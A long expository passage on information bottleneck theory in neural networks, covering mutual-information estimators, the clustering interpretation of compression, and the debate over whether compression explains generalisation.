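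Sliced mutual information violates the data processing inequality and gives higher values when information is repeated across coordinates. For example, two Gaussian vectors might have 100 coordinates each, with a correlation of 0.9 between each coordinate and its counterpart in the other vector. Their mutual information is 83 nats, but their sliced value is only 0.004 nats because two random directions in 100 dimensions are almost perpendicular. Replacing all the coordinates of each vector with copies of its first one discards 99% of the shared information, leaving 0.83 nats, but raises the sliced value to 0.83 nats.

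Sliced mutual information also saturates. As the correlation approaches 1, mutual information grows without limit, but the sliced value for vectors of dimension d stays below 3/(d − 1) nats. A narrow layer can therefore score higher than a wide one merely because it is narrow. Semenenko and colleagues found a similar decline with dimension for three non-Gaussian distributions.

### Benchmarks with known answers

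Gaussian vectors are convenient for testing because their mutual information has a formula, but good results on them may not carry over to other data. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced a more varied set of distributions whose mutual information is known. Poor results on Gaussian data may not carry over either. In *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024), every estimator was inaccurate on Gaussian data with 16 independent sources of information, while some remained accurate on images and text.

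The most extensive comparison, *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026), found that no method was best in every setting. Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate in low dimensions, although they needed the least computation. When both the dimension and the mutual information were high, the best method was MINDE, which compares two diffusion models, the kind of model behind many image generators. With 100,000 samples of 64-dimensional Gaussian vectors, MINDE estimated about 100 nats when the true value was 128. Foresti and colleagues then passed each coordinate through an invertible function that made its distribution uniform. This doesn't change the mutual information, but MINDE's estimate fell to about 50 nats.

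Their results also support compressing first. They paired images by class so that each pair shared up to 2.3 nats of information. At that maximum, MINE was off by 0.40 nats on raw pictures of digits. On colour photographs that a trained image network had reduced to 16 numbers, MINE, InfoNCE and the Kraskov estimator were each off by about 0.01 nats. The pairs shared only their class, which such a network extracts easily. But a weighted nearest-neighbour method, the best performer in the tests by Butakov and colleagues, had an error as large as the true value on the same 16 numbers. An analyst therefore needs to test an estimator on data that resemble the layer in question, rather than rely on its record elsewhere.

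Very high mutual information is hard to measure even in simple cases. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, it equals −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is 6.56 nats when ρ = 0.999999. There, an error of one millionth in ρ, roughly the precision of 32-bit arithmetic, changes the result substantially.

### A check from Fano's inequality

For label information, a network's accuracy provides a check that needs no artificial data. Anyone who knows a layer's activations can run the rest of the network and obtain its guess. The only remaining uncertainty is whether the guess is wrong and, if so, which of the other labels is correct. With |Y| equally likely classes and an error rate of e, this gives Fano's inequality:

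I(T;Y) ≥ log₂|Y| − h(e) − e log₂(|Y| − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. For ten classes and an accuracy of 96.93%, e is 0.0307 and the minimum is 3.322 − 0.198 − 0.097 = 3.03 bits. The maximum is the entropy of the labels, 3.32 bits, so the true value must lie in a narrow range.

Geiger's review discusses a network for handwritten digits with exactly this accuracy, for which a published kernel estimate put the last layer's label information at about 1 bit. A layer with only 1 bit would limit accuracy to about 58%, so the estimator failed. Geiger suggests that the kernel was too wide or the data too few. The kernel is the likelier cause, because a shortage of data usually pushes label information up. The estimate may even be accurate for the blurred activations T + Z, but the network does not use those. (The review prints Fano's inequality with a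 plus sign before the entropy term. That version would require 3.42 bits, more than the labels contain, so the sign should be a minus.)

The same check casts doubt on a MINE estimate in the review. The estimate reached only 2.2 bits for another digit classifier, after the researchers had added noise for the analysis. With 2.2 bits, the classifier could be at most 84% accurate, well below what such networks normally achieve.

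Fano's inequality also sets a minimum for the horizontal axis, since a layer cannot carry more information about the label than about the input. But the inequality can reveal only estimates that are too low. A plug-in estimate inflated by too few samples would pass, so the analyst still needs to repeat the calculation with shuffled labels.

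## Interpreting a fall in measured information

When an estimate of I(X;T) falls during training in a deterministic network with continuous activations, the cause is usually a change in the layer's geometry rather than a loss of information about the input. The true value is infinite or stays at log N. Training moves the activation vectors, and once two of them are closer together than the bin width or the noise level, the estimator can no longer distinguish them, even though the exact activations still differ.

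Goldfeld and colleagues compare a layer to a noisy communication line. A sender transmits one of several voltages, the line adds noise, and the receiver must work out which voltage was sent. The receiver can easily distinguish only voltages that are far apart relative to the noise. Each input's noiseless activation vector corresponds to a voltage, and the information is roughly the logarithm of the number of groups of these vectors that remain distinguishable.

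### One neuron and four inputs

Their smallest example is a single noisy neuron,

T = tanh(wX + b) + Z

where the noise Z has standard deviation 0.01. The input is −3, −1, 1 or 3. The neuron should output −1 for the first three and 1 for the last. Training starts at w = 0 and gradually increases the weight, while the bias b stays close to −2.3w, which puts the steep part of tanh between the inputs 1 and 3. The table follows from these values, with the four inputs equally likely.

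| Weight w | Noiseless activations for −3, −1, 1 and 3 | Distinguishable groups | I(X;T), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.485, −0.319, −0.129, 0.070 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −1.000, −0.997, −0.862, 0.604 | 3 | 1.51 |
| 3 | −1.000, −1.000, −0.999, 0.970 | 2 | 0.81 |

At first all four activations are the same, so the output carries no information. As the weight grows they spread out, and the information rises to its maximum of 2 bits. Then the activations for −3 and −1 both approach −1, the lower limit of tanh, until the gap between them is only about a quarter of the noise level. Later the activation for 1 approaches −1 too. In the training run, the information dipped each time activations merged, around epochs 1,000 and 10,000. It ended at 0.81 bits, the entropy of the label, because the neuron then separated the inputs only by label.

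Without the noise, the four activations would differ at every weight above zero, and I(X;T) would stay at 2 bits. Much stronger noise would hide both mergers.

### Clustering in the 2017 network

Goldfeld and colleagues then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to the tanh network from the 2017 experiment. The network classified 97% of test inputs correctly. Its fifth hidden layer has three neurons, so they could plot every activation vector as a point in a cube. Early in training, around epoch 28, the points were spreading out along a curve, and I(X;T) had risen. At about epoch 80, the points began to cluster, and I(X;T) fell. It fell further as tanh pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube.

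To test whether clustering caused the fall, they trained the network again with a penalty that keeps each weight matrix A close to orthonormal. An orthonormal matrix can rotate or project its input but cannot stretch it. After each ordinary training step, they updated the weights again:

A ← A − α(AAᵀ − I)A

Here I is the identity matrix and α, set to 0.00005, is the strength of the penalty. If A stretches some direction by a factor c, the update changes c to c − α(c² − 1)c. This moves the factor closer to 1, so the weights cannot easily become large enough to push tanh into its flat regions.

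With the penalty, compression disappeared apart from small fluctuations at the start. Most neurons did not saturate, and the points formed no tight clusters. Test accuracy was 98%. The test loss did not rise, whereas in the network without the penalty it began to rise at about epoch 3,200, while layers 4 and 5 were still compressing. A one-point difference in accuracy is too small to show that preventing clusters helps, and the penalty may have helped in some other way. But the result shows that this network could do the task at least as well without compression.

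Clustering can also occur without saturation. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a version of the network with no activation function, so each layer only computed weighted sums and added noise. Its points formed several clusters as successive layers projected them into fewer dimensions, and I(X;T) fell. This network reached only 89% accuracy, because a linear network cannot represent the rule as well as a nonlinear one.

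Leaky ReLU, which doesn't saturate either, can have the same effect. In a chain of two neurons with inputs from 1 to 8, the first neuron learned a negative weight that put inputs 5 to 8 on the shallow part of its curve. The slope there is a tenth of the slope elsewhere, which drew those four activations together and lowered the information. Goldfeld and colleagues chose the starting weights to make this compression easy to see, so the example proves only that it can happen.

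Their ReLU version of the 2017 network showed almost no compression. Many activations gathered at zero, but the positive ones kept spreading out, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Activations can therefore cluster while the measured information stays flat. In a tanh network with much stronger noise, the points also clustered and the neurons saturated, but the information barely fell because the noise had already blurred the points within each cluster before they moved together.

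These experiments used noisy networks, whereas the 2017 plots came from applying bins to a deterministic network. Goldfeld and colleagues therefore also computed the binned entropy of their noisy networks, with bins ten times as wide as the noise level. The binned entropy differed in value from I(X;T), but the two rose and fell together. Binned entropy falls when points cluster because they occupy fewer bins. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe the 2017 compression phase as a property of the binned quantity, not of the true mutual information.

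### Clustering and shrinking

Goldfeld and colleagues think clustering is the phenomenon researchers should study. Geiger concludes more broadly in his review that a binned estimate falls when more points share a bin, which can happen because the points form dense clusters or because the whole cloud shrinks. Saturating activation functions encourage clustering, and penalties on large weights encourage shrinking. He finds the same ambiguity in kernel estimates with a fixed width, because halving all the activations has the same effect as doubling the width.

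The distances between points can separate the two causes. Adilova and colleagues use a measure of clustering based on V, the average squared distance of a class's points from their mean, and D, the distance between two class means. For two classes it is

(V₀ + V₁)/(2D²)

With more classes, the measure averages this value over all pairs. It is small when the clusters are tight and far apart, and it doesn't change if every activation shrinks by the same factor.

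Suppose a neuron's activations are 0.5 and 2.5 for two inputs with label 0, and 5.5 and 7.5 for two inputs with label 1. The table compares dividing all four activations by 4 with moving the activations in each class closer to their class mean. The fixed bins are 2 units wide and start at zero, while the four adaptive bins divide the current range of activations.

| Activations | Fixed bins, bits | Adaptive bins, bits | Label information with fixed bins, bits | Clustering measure |
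|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 2.5 and 5.5, 7.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Shrunk: 0.125, 0.625 and 1.375, 1.875 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Clustered: 1.4, 1.6 and 6.4, 6.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0004 |

With fixed bins, the estimate falls in both cases, but only clustering lowers the adaptive estimate and the clustering measure. Clustering by class can also explain the fitting phase, because the measured label information rises to its maximum if each class moves into its own set of bins. The same geometric process can therefore produce both movements across the information plane.

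In real networks, a layer's activations can spread out and cluster at the same time. Basirat and colleagues trained a classifier on Brightness MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits with added brightness, which lowers the contrast and brings the classes closer together. In a layer of two neurons, the region containing the activations grew from about 10 by 8 units to 31 by 27 over training. Even so, the fixed-bin estimate fell after about epoch 30, because the clusters were tightening inside the growing region.

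Geiger concludes that the information plane can still be useful as a picture of geometry. It summarises a whole layer's spread and class separation, which accuracy curves do not show, in two numbers per epoch. But he warns that planes from different estimators show different things even when their axes have the same labels. Two studies that disagree about compression therefore contradict each other only if they used the same estimator.

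Basirat and colleagues trained a small tanh network without any penalty on its weights, so that it would overfit. On test images, the measured label information in its second layer rose to 3.26 bits at around epoch 75, when test accuracy began to drop from 93% to 90%, and then fell to 3.14 bits. These values are probably too high, because ten tanh neurons with bins 0.5 wide have about a million possible states and the test set has only 10,000 images. The timing still suggests that the classes became harder to separate as the network overfitted.

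### A bound from within-class distances

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, proved a theorem that relates clustering to information. Neural collapse is the tendency of a classifier's last hidden layer, late in training, to draw all examples of a class towards a single point. Let B be the length of the longest activation vector, and let T be the layer's activations plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation sB. The theorem concerns the information about the input that says nothing about the label:

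I(X;T) − I(T;Y) ≤ V/(2s²) nats

Here V is the average squared distance between an activation vector and its class mean, divided by B². The proof compares the noise distribution around each activation vector with one of the same width around the class mean. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two distributions is the squared distance between their centers divided by twice the noise variance. Within a class, the mutual information cannot exceed the average of these divergences.

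With s = 0.01, a V of 0.0001 limits this superfluous information to 0.5 nats. A V of 0.01 gives a limit of 50 nats, which is useless for 10,000 images because the information cannot exceed 9.2 nats. Tight clusters therefore guarantee that superfluous information is low, but it can also be low when clusters are loose. Because the noise scales with B, shrinking the whole layer does not change the bound.

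Sakamoto and Sato also explain why compression may come late. They proved that clusters can take much longer to tighten than the network takes to fit its training data. The proof applies to gradient descent with a squared-error loss and a penalty on large weights, under assumptions about the architecture and the starting weights. The time their theorem allows for tightening is inversely proportional to the penalty's strength. In experiments on handwritten digits, a stronger penalty made both V and the estimated superfluous information fall earlier, although the estimate lagged slightly at the two strongest penalties. Some estimates were negative, so the trend is more reliable than the values.

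### Networks that adjust their own noise

The link between clustering and low information depends on the noise level staying fixed. In a simple model of a two-dimensional layer, Adilova and colleagues derive

I(X;T|Y) = ln(1 + v/s²) nats

where v is the variance of the noiseless activations within a class, in each dimension, and s² is the variance of the noise. Halving v and doubling s² lower the information equally, but only the first tightens the clusters. The second spreads them out.

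In about 500 trained networks, tighter clusters tended to go with more information. Some of these networks learned how much noise to add to their activations, under a training objective that penalised information about the input. In those networks, the rank correlation between the clustering measure and the information was −0.75 on training data. The measure is lower for tighter clusters, so the negative correlation means that networks with tighter clusters tended to keep more information. In networks with dropout of fixed strength, the correlation was −0.46, and it became positive under some training settings.

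This does not contradict the results of Goldfeld and colleagues, who fixed the noise and followed one network's activations during training. Adilova and colleagues compared finished networks, and in many of them the noise varied. Anyone studying a network with learned noise therefore needs to record the noise level along with the measured information.

### Why discrete networks are different

Geiger does not apply the geometric reading to networks whose activations are discrete. If a layer's neurons output only 0 or 1, two inputs give the layer either the same state or different states. The distance between states doesn't affect the entropy, which stays the same if every 1 is replaced with a 10. The analyst doesn't have to choose a bin width or noise level, and counts the same states that the next layer receives. So when two inputs produce the same state, the network itself has lost the difference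 between them.

Geometry still matters before the thresholds are applied, because two inputs produce the same activations when their weighted sums fall on the same side of the threshold at every neuron. But the thresholds are part of the network, not the measurement, so a fall in the true entropy is a loss of information. The analyst still needs enough samples to estimate that entropy.

Discrete networks do not always compress in a separate phase, or at all. Geiger describes one study of binary networks in which every layer fitted and compressed at the same time. The study's layers for handwritten digits had 20 neurons, well above the limit of about ten that Nothnagel and Geiger recommend for datasets of that size. Another study used neurons that were random as well as binary, which allowed an exact calculation. Information about the input rose throughout training, even when the training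 objective penalised it.

### A diagnostic procedure

For continuous activations, an analyst who sees a fall in measured information can look for its cause as follows, after checking that the estimate is not stuck near log N:

1. **Rescale the layer.** At each epoch, divide all the activations by one number, such as the root-mean-square distance of the vectors from their mean, and repeat the estimate with the same bins or noise. A single number for the whole layer preserves the relative distances between points. Rescaling each neuron separately, as adaptive bins do, also removes differences between the neurons' ranges.
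2. **Vary the resolution.** Repeat the estimate at several bin widths or noise levels, from a small fraction of the layer's spread up to the whole spread. With bins, shift the edges as well, because a cluster that crosses an edge counts as two groups.
3. **Compare distances.** Plot histograms of the distances between pairs of points from the same class and from different classes, and calculate the clustering measure at each epoch.

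| After rescaling, the fall in information | Clustering measure | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Disappears | Steady | The whole layer shrank |
| Remains at several resolutions | Falls | Points of the same class moved together |
| Remains at several resolutions | Steady or rises | Points merged regardless of class |
| Appears at only one resolution or one position of the edges | Steady | The choice of bins or noise |
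| Was absent from the start, with values near log N | Falls | Points clustered, but the bins are too fine or the layer too wide to show it |

The resolution at which the fall appears also indicates the size of the clusters. If the fall appears with wide bins but not with narrow ones, the points have moved closer together, but the narrow bins still separate them. When points merge regardless of class, information about the label should fall too. In an extreme case, Basirat and colleagues penalised large weights so strongly that all the points in a layer fell into a single bin, and accuracy dropped to about 11%, close to guessing.

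### When to measure distances directly

In wide layers, distances between pairs are usually a better measure of clustering than binned entropy. In Goldfeld and colleagues' convolutional digit classifier, the binned entropy of whole layers stayed near its maximum, while histograms of distances showed the clustering. Pairs of original images from the same class tended to be closer than pairs from different classes, but the two distributions overlapped heavily. The two convolutional layers barely reduced the overlap. In the two fully connected layers after them, the distributions had separated after one epoch.

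Measuring distances does not require estimating how often each state occurs, so it avoids the ceiling at log N. But if a class forms two tight clusters far apart, its variance is large, which makes the class look spread out on the clustering measure. A histogram would show two peaks, and binned entropy would be low. Neurons with large activations can also dominate the distances, even if later layers make little use of them.

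The choice of scale matters here too. Sakamoto and Sato point out that a measure divided by the distance between classes need not approach zero when all the points collapse to one place. Their own measure, V, does approach zero, but it is divided by the length of the longest activation vector, so adding a large constant to every activation would lower V without moving any points closer together.

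For a network with discrete activations or internal noise, the information estimate is still the better measure of what the next layer can distinguish. Distances between noiseless activations do not show this unless the analyst also compares them with the noise.

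## Testing whether compression is optimal and whether it explains generalisation

In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported a compression phase in training. They argued that the randomness of training causes compression, that compression brings the layers to the theoretical optimum, and that it is "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting". These claims could be wrong even if the binned measurements are right, and later researchers tested each one.

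### Random training steps as the cause

In stochastic gradient descent, the gradient sets the direction of each step and varies from one random batch to the next. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked its average and variation in every layer. Early in training, in what they called the drift phase, the average was much larger than the variation, and the weights moved steadily towards lower error. After about 350 epochs, in what they called the diffusion phase, the variation was much larger than the average, and the weights moved almost at random. The diffusion phase began at about the epoch when measured I(X;T) started to fall.

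Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the fall in I(X;T) to diffusion, during which the weights wander at random but must keep the training error small. Given enough time, the weights spread over all the values that satisfy this constraint, so their distribution reaches the highest entropy the constraint allows. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that this also maximises H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains once the layer's activations are known. Since H(X) is constant, I(X;T) would fall to its minimum.

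*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2021), a doctoral thesis supervised by Tishby, provides further evidence. Changing the batch size changed when diffusion began, and the start of compression shifted roughly linearly with it.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also used diffusion to explain why deep networks train faster. The entropy of a simple random walk grows with the logarithm of time, so compressing a layer by ΔI takes a number of steps proportional to exp(ΔI/D), where D sets the speed of diffusion. If D is 1, compressing one layer by 6 nats takes about 400 units of time, but compressing three layers by 2 nats each takes only about 22 in total. In their experiment, a network with one hidden layer still had little information about the label after 10,000 epochs, while the output of a network with six had all of it within 400. The timing of this speed-up fits the explanation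 badly, because if diffusion begins at around epoch 350, the six-layer network had learned nearly everything before diffusion had much time to act.

Saxe and colleagues object to inferring uncertainty about the input from the entropy of the weights. The entropy of the weights measures how much the results of many training runs vary, while H(X|T) measures how uncertain the input remains given the activations of one trained network. Suppose training settles at random on one of the 24 ways to assign four distinct activations to four equally likely inputs. The choice of network then has an entropy of log₂ 24, or 4.6 bits, the highest possible. But each network gives every input a different activation, so I(X;T) is 2 bits in each run. The activation would be uninformative only to someone who didn't know which network had produced it.

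They also tested the claim that diffusion causes compression by training networks on the full dataset at every step. The current weights then determine the next step exactly, so no diffusion can occur. The tanh networks compressed about as strongly as they did with random batches, and the ReLU networks did not compress under either method. The change from a large average gradient to a small one appeared in every network they examined, including ReLU networks for handwritten digits and linear networks that never compressed. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had found the same change on handwritten digits and inferred from it that compression would occur there too.

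These results show that compression in the 2017 network does not require random steps. The training algorithm may still affect how much a network compresses. Geiger cites a study in which stochastic gradient descent compressed the output layer more than Adam, an algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight. The batch-size result is also compatible with a common cause, since the average gradient shrinks and the tanh neurons saturate around the time the network has fitted its training data.

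### The optimal curve and the 2017 test

The theoretical optimum is the information bottleneck curve. For each β, a representation that minimises I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) must satisfy

p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−β D(x,t))/Z

where D(x,t) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label probabilities for input x and those for state t, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. An optimal representation therefore tends to assign an input to states with similar label probabilities. When β is small the assignment is loose, and when β is large almost every input goes to its best match. If the labels are noisy enough, the curve bends smoothly, and its slope at each point is 1/β.

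Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used this equation to test their trained layers. For each layer, they calculated the label probabilities for each binned state and used the equation to find the optimal assignment of inputs to states for every β. They then chose the β whose optimal assignment was closest to the layer's own. Averaged over 50 networks, the five layers were close to the theoretical curve, and the curve's slope near each layer matched that layer's 1/β. The values of β decreased towards the output, so the trade-off seemed to shift towards compression in later layers.

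Satisfying the equation is only weak evidence that a layer is optimal. A layer that maps every input to the same state also satisfies it, for every β, because D(x,t) then has only one value for each input. The distance from the curve is a stricter test, but it depends on the bins. Without binning, every layer of the 2017 network has 12 bits of information about the input, far more than the task requires.

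### When the input determines the label

In many classification tasks each input X has only one correct label Y, so Y is a function of X. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, showed that the optimal curve then has a simple shape. By the data processing inequality, a representation T cannot have more information about the label than about the input, so I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;T). Nor can it have more information about the label than the label contains, so I(T;Y) ≤ H(Y). The curve therefore cannot rise above the smaller of these limits.

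To show that it reaches them, let T copy the label with probability α and otherwise be blank. Someone who sees a copy knows the label, and someone who sees a blank has learned nothing about it, so H(Y|T) = (1 − α)H(Y) and

I(T;Y) = αH(Y)

Once the label is known, the rest of the input says nothing more about T, so I(X;T) is also αH(Y). As α goes from 0 to 1, this variable passes through every point on the line I(T;Y) = I(X;T), up to the corner where both equal H(Y). Beyond the corner, one can add irrelevant details of the input to a perfect copy of the label, which raises I(X;T) and leaves I(T;Y) unchanged. The whole curve is therefore

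I(T;Y) = min(I(X;T), H(Y))

For ten equally common digits, it rises in a straight line to 3.32 bits and then stays flat.

As a result, varying β no longer traces out the curve. On the rising part, where both quantities equal some value r, the objective is (1 − β)r, which is smallest at the corner for every β above 1 and at r = 0 for every β below 1. At β = 1, all points on the rising part tie. This also happened in the four-input example, where merging the inputs by label was the best choice for every β above 1.

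Kolchinsky and colleagues confirmed this on handwritten digits, using a network with a noisy two-neuron layer. They found only three kinds of solution, whatever weight they gave to compression: no compression, with about 8 nats of input information; one tight cluster for each digit; and a single cluster for everything. They then squared the compression term and maximised I(T;Y) − γI(X;T)². On the rising part this equals r − γr², which peaks at r = 1/(2γ), so each γ gives a different point until the peak reaches the corner. In practice, increasing γ reduced the number of clusters from ten to six, then three, then one.

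Another consequence is that an optimal representation need not be interesting. For example, an optimal representation of photographs need not merge border collies with golden retrievers before merging either with teapots. The variable that is sometimes blank is equally optimal, and it groups nothing by similarity. In one of the three-cluster solutions for handwritten digits, 1 and 7 each had their own cluster, and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs with the same γ grouped the digits differently.

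The result also limits how much layers can differ in label information. If a classifier makes no errors on the data used for the measurement, Fano's inequality implies that its last hidden layer has all H(Y) bits of label information, and the data processing inequality implies that every earlier layer does too. The layers can then differ only in compression, so they cannot make the trade-off between prediction and compression that the 2017 paper suggested. If the error rate is small, layers can differ only slightly in label information. With ten equally common classes and a 1% error rate, no layer can have lost more than 0.11 of the 3.32 bits.

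All these layers lie on the flat part of the curve, as does the raw input. When the input determines the label, a layer on the optimal curve beyond the corner has kept all the label information but may not have compressed the input at all. In the experiment on handwritten digits, training without a compression penalty left about 8 nats of input information in the layer, although 2.3 nats would have been enough.

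Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby softened their labels to avoid exact determinism, but only slightly. With balanced labels and I(X;Y) at 0.99 bits, knowing the input leaves only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the label. A representation that records only the likelier label for each input has at most 1 bit of input information. It is wrong at most 0.5% of the time, so it has at least 0.95 bits of label information by Fano's inequality. The optimal curve can therefore rise by no more than about 0.04 bits between 1 and 12 bits of input information. Almost any layer that predicts well will have close to the optimal amount of label information, whether or not it has compressed.

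Kolchinsky and colleagues stress that their results neither prove nor disprove that training favours compressed representations. The caveats matter less when the input does not fully determine the label, as in predicting the next word of a text. Researchers have since claimed that language models approach the optimum too.

### Counterexamples to the link with generalisation

The 2017 paper itself reports a case where compression did harm. When Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained networks on only 5% of the patterns, about 200 of the 4,096, the layers lost information about the label during the compression phase. They called this overfitting and attributed it largely to compression, which had removed relevant as well as irrelevant information.

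Saxe and colleagues looked for the opposite case, good generalisation without compression, in networks simple enough to analyse exactly. One linear network, the teacher, produced the data by taking a weighted sum of 100 random inputs and adding noise. Another, the student, learned from 100 such examples. Since a student with no activation function computes W·X for a single overall matrix W, its expected error on new data is

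‖W₀ − W‖² + σ²

where W₀ contains the teacher's weights and σ² is the variance of the teacher's noise. The activations are Gaussian, so the information has an exact formula too, once the analyst assumes some noise in the hidden layer. The student generalised acceptably, and its measured I(X;T) never fell. Another linear student overfitted badly, and its I(X;T) did not fall either.

They also trained tanh networks on 30% of the patterns from the 2017 task. These networks overfitted modestly while continuing to compress. Together with the earlier results, this gives an example of every combination:

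| | Generalised well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | tanh network, most patterns used for training | tanh network, 30% of patterns |
| Did not compress | ReLU network; linear student | Another linear student |

Measured compression is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. The examples do not rule out that compression helps on average or in certain kinds of network.

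One objection to the linear experiment is that all the inputs mattered about equally, so ignoring any of them would not have helped the student. Saxe and colleagues therefore ran a version with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, to which the teacher gave zero weight. Information about the relevant inputs rose throughout training. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while the network was still learning the relevant ones. Total I(X;T) increased because the gain was larger than the loss.

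This experiment supports the intuition behind the information bottleneck, because the network learned to discard information the task didn't require. But it did so during fitting, not in a separate later phase, and this compression wasn't visible on the horizontal axis of the information plane. To detect this kind of compression, an analyst has to measure the irrelevant information separately, which requires knowing which parts of the input are irrelevant.

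### The evidence across studies

The 20 studies in Geiger's review reach different conclusions about whether networks compress. Six argued against a causal link between compression and generalisation, and Geiger finds the evidence against it more convincing. Wide layers and convolutional layers often keep nearly every input distinct in networks that classify well. Researchers have also built accurate networks that are invertible by design, so their hidden layers cannot lose information about the input.

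The most consistent support for a link comes from the output layer, where some studies found that stronger compression went with better generalisation. Geiger points out that this is expected. The output layer expresses the network's confidence in each class, and as that confidence grows, the outputs fall into fewer distinct patterns.

Most of these studies depend on bins or assumed noise, but Nothnagel and Geiger avoided both by using 375 binary networks. They trained the networks on four datasets: the 2017 task, handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They measured compression as the percentage by which the average I(X;T) over the last 50 epochs fell below its highest value in training. In a large majority of experiments, the fall was at least 25%.

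One network for handwritten digits behaved much as the information bottleneck would predict. Its last hidden layer ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 bits, so it had nearly collapsed to one binary pattern per digit, and its accuracy was 96.8%. Across all the networks, though, those that compressed more were not reliably more accurate. The table gives rank correlations between final I(X;T) in the last hidden layer and accuracy on held-out data. A negative value means networks with lower I(X;T) tended to be more accurate.

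| Dataset | Network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 task | Small, fully connected | 0.55 |
| Handwritten digits | Wide first layer, then 20, 20, 20 and 10 neurons | −0.76 |
| Handwritten digits | Hourglass, with a narrow middle layer | 0.78 |
| Clothing | Wide first layer, then 20, 20, 20 and 10 neurons | −0.36 |
| Clothing | Bottleneck, with a narrow layer near the output | 0.86 |
| Colour photographs | LeNet5, an early convolutional design | −0.64 |
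| Colour photographs | LeNet5 with other layer widths | 0.49 |

Of the 19 reported correlations, 16 were statistically significant: 12 positive and four negative. Greater compression was therefore associated with worse performance more often than with better performance.

Underfitting can explain much of this. Input information always splits into two parts,

I(X;T) = I(T;Y) + I(X;T|Y)

where the second part is superfluous information, which says nothing about the label. I(X;T) falls when a layer loses superfluous information, which may be harmless or useful, but it also falls when the layer loses label information. Suppose a layer has all 3.3 bits about ten classes and 2 superfluous bits. Removing the superfluous bits lowers I(X;T) from 5.3 to 3.3 and leaves the classes separate. If the layer then merges the classes in pairs, I(X;T) falls to 2.3 bits, and accuracy cannot exceed 50%.

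The design of some networks makes such losses unavoidable. In the hourglass and bottleneck groups, the narrow layer had between two and ten neurons. Two binary neurons have only four states, so a network with that layer can recognise at most four of ten classes. Both its information and accuracy must be low, which raises the correlation in these groups.

In other groups the networks differed in weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For a small version of LeNet5 on colour photographs, a stronger penalty lowered I(X;T) steadily, while accuracy first rose and then fell as the networks went from overfitting to underfitting. The sign of the correlation between I(X;T) and accuracy therefore depends on which penalties the experimenter includes. The strongest negative correlation, −0.76, came from a group in which stronger penalties raised I(X;T) and lowered accuracy. Nothnagel and Geiger have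 no explanation for the rise in I(X;T). The penalty affected both quantities, so the correlation is not evidence that one influenced the other.

### The case for the defence

In the thesis, Shwartz-Ziv answers the critics mainly by citing the objection that Chelombiev and colleagues raised to a fixed noise level and a single range of bins. Shwartz-Ziv also cites Darlow and Storkey, who trained a separate network to generate images from the activations of a ResNet, a large image classifier. They observed that information about the input rose briefly and then fell over a longer period. Images generated from the compressed layers varied more but kept the features relevant to their class. This is some of the best evidence for the original picture in a realistic network, though the estimate covers only the information that the image generator could use.

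Shwartz-Ziv suggests that the hidden layers of an invertible network may gradually separate relevant from irrelevant information, so that the final classification step can discard what is irrelevant. This is plausible, but it would mean that hidden layers can help a network generalise without compressing.

It is less clear whether evidence from infinitely wide networks supports a causal link between compression and generalisation. Geiger counts a study of these networks by Schwartz-Ziv and Alemi among those against such a link, while the thesis says that compression contributed to generalisation in the same family of networks.

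The thesis includes a 2019 manuscript by Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby that aimed to prove the link. It concerns the generalisation gap, the gap between the loss on new data and on the training data. The proposed bound, which was to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, is

gap ≤ √[(2^I(X;T) + ln(2/δ))/(2N)]

If it were correct, removing one bit of input information would be worth about as much as doubling the number of training examples, N.

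The bound fails when the network learns its representation from the same training data. Suppose there are about a billion equally likely inputs, half with each label, and a network trains on 1,000 of them. It memorises the training inputs with label 1 and outputs 1 for those and 0 for everything else. Its training error is zero, but on new inputs it is wrong half the time, so the gap is 0.5. Since the output is almost always 0, the representation is extremely compressed and I(X;T) is nearly zero. For δ = 0.05, the formula then gives a maximum gap of only 0.05.

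### A valid generalisation bound

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a bound that accounts for memorisation. Let S be the training set and φ the function that the network computes from the input up to layer T. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they showed that with high probability

gap ≲ √[(I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S) + 1)/N]

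The first term is the superfluous information in the layer. The second is the information that the learned function φ contains about the training set, across random draws of that set. The bound holds for every hidden layer, so the layer with the lowest value gives the best guarantee. Later layers tend to have less superfluous information, but for those layers φ includes more trained weights and so contains more information about the training set.

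In the memorisation example, the network stores about 500 inputs out of a billion, which is roughly 11,000 bits about the training set. This is far more than N, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee. If φ doesn't depend on the training set, for example because those layers were trained on other data, the second term disappears. The bound then grows with the square root of the superfluous information, whereas the 2019 formula grows exponentially with I(X;T).

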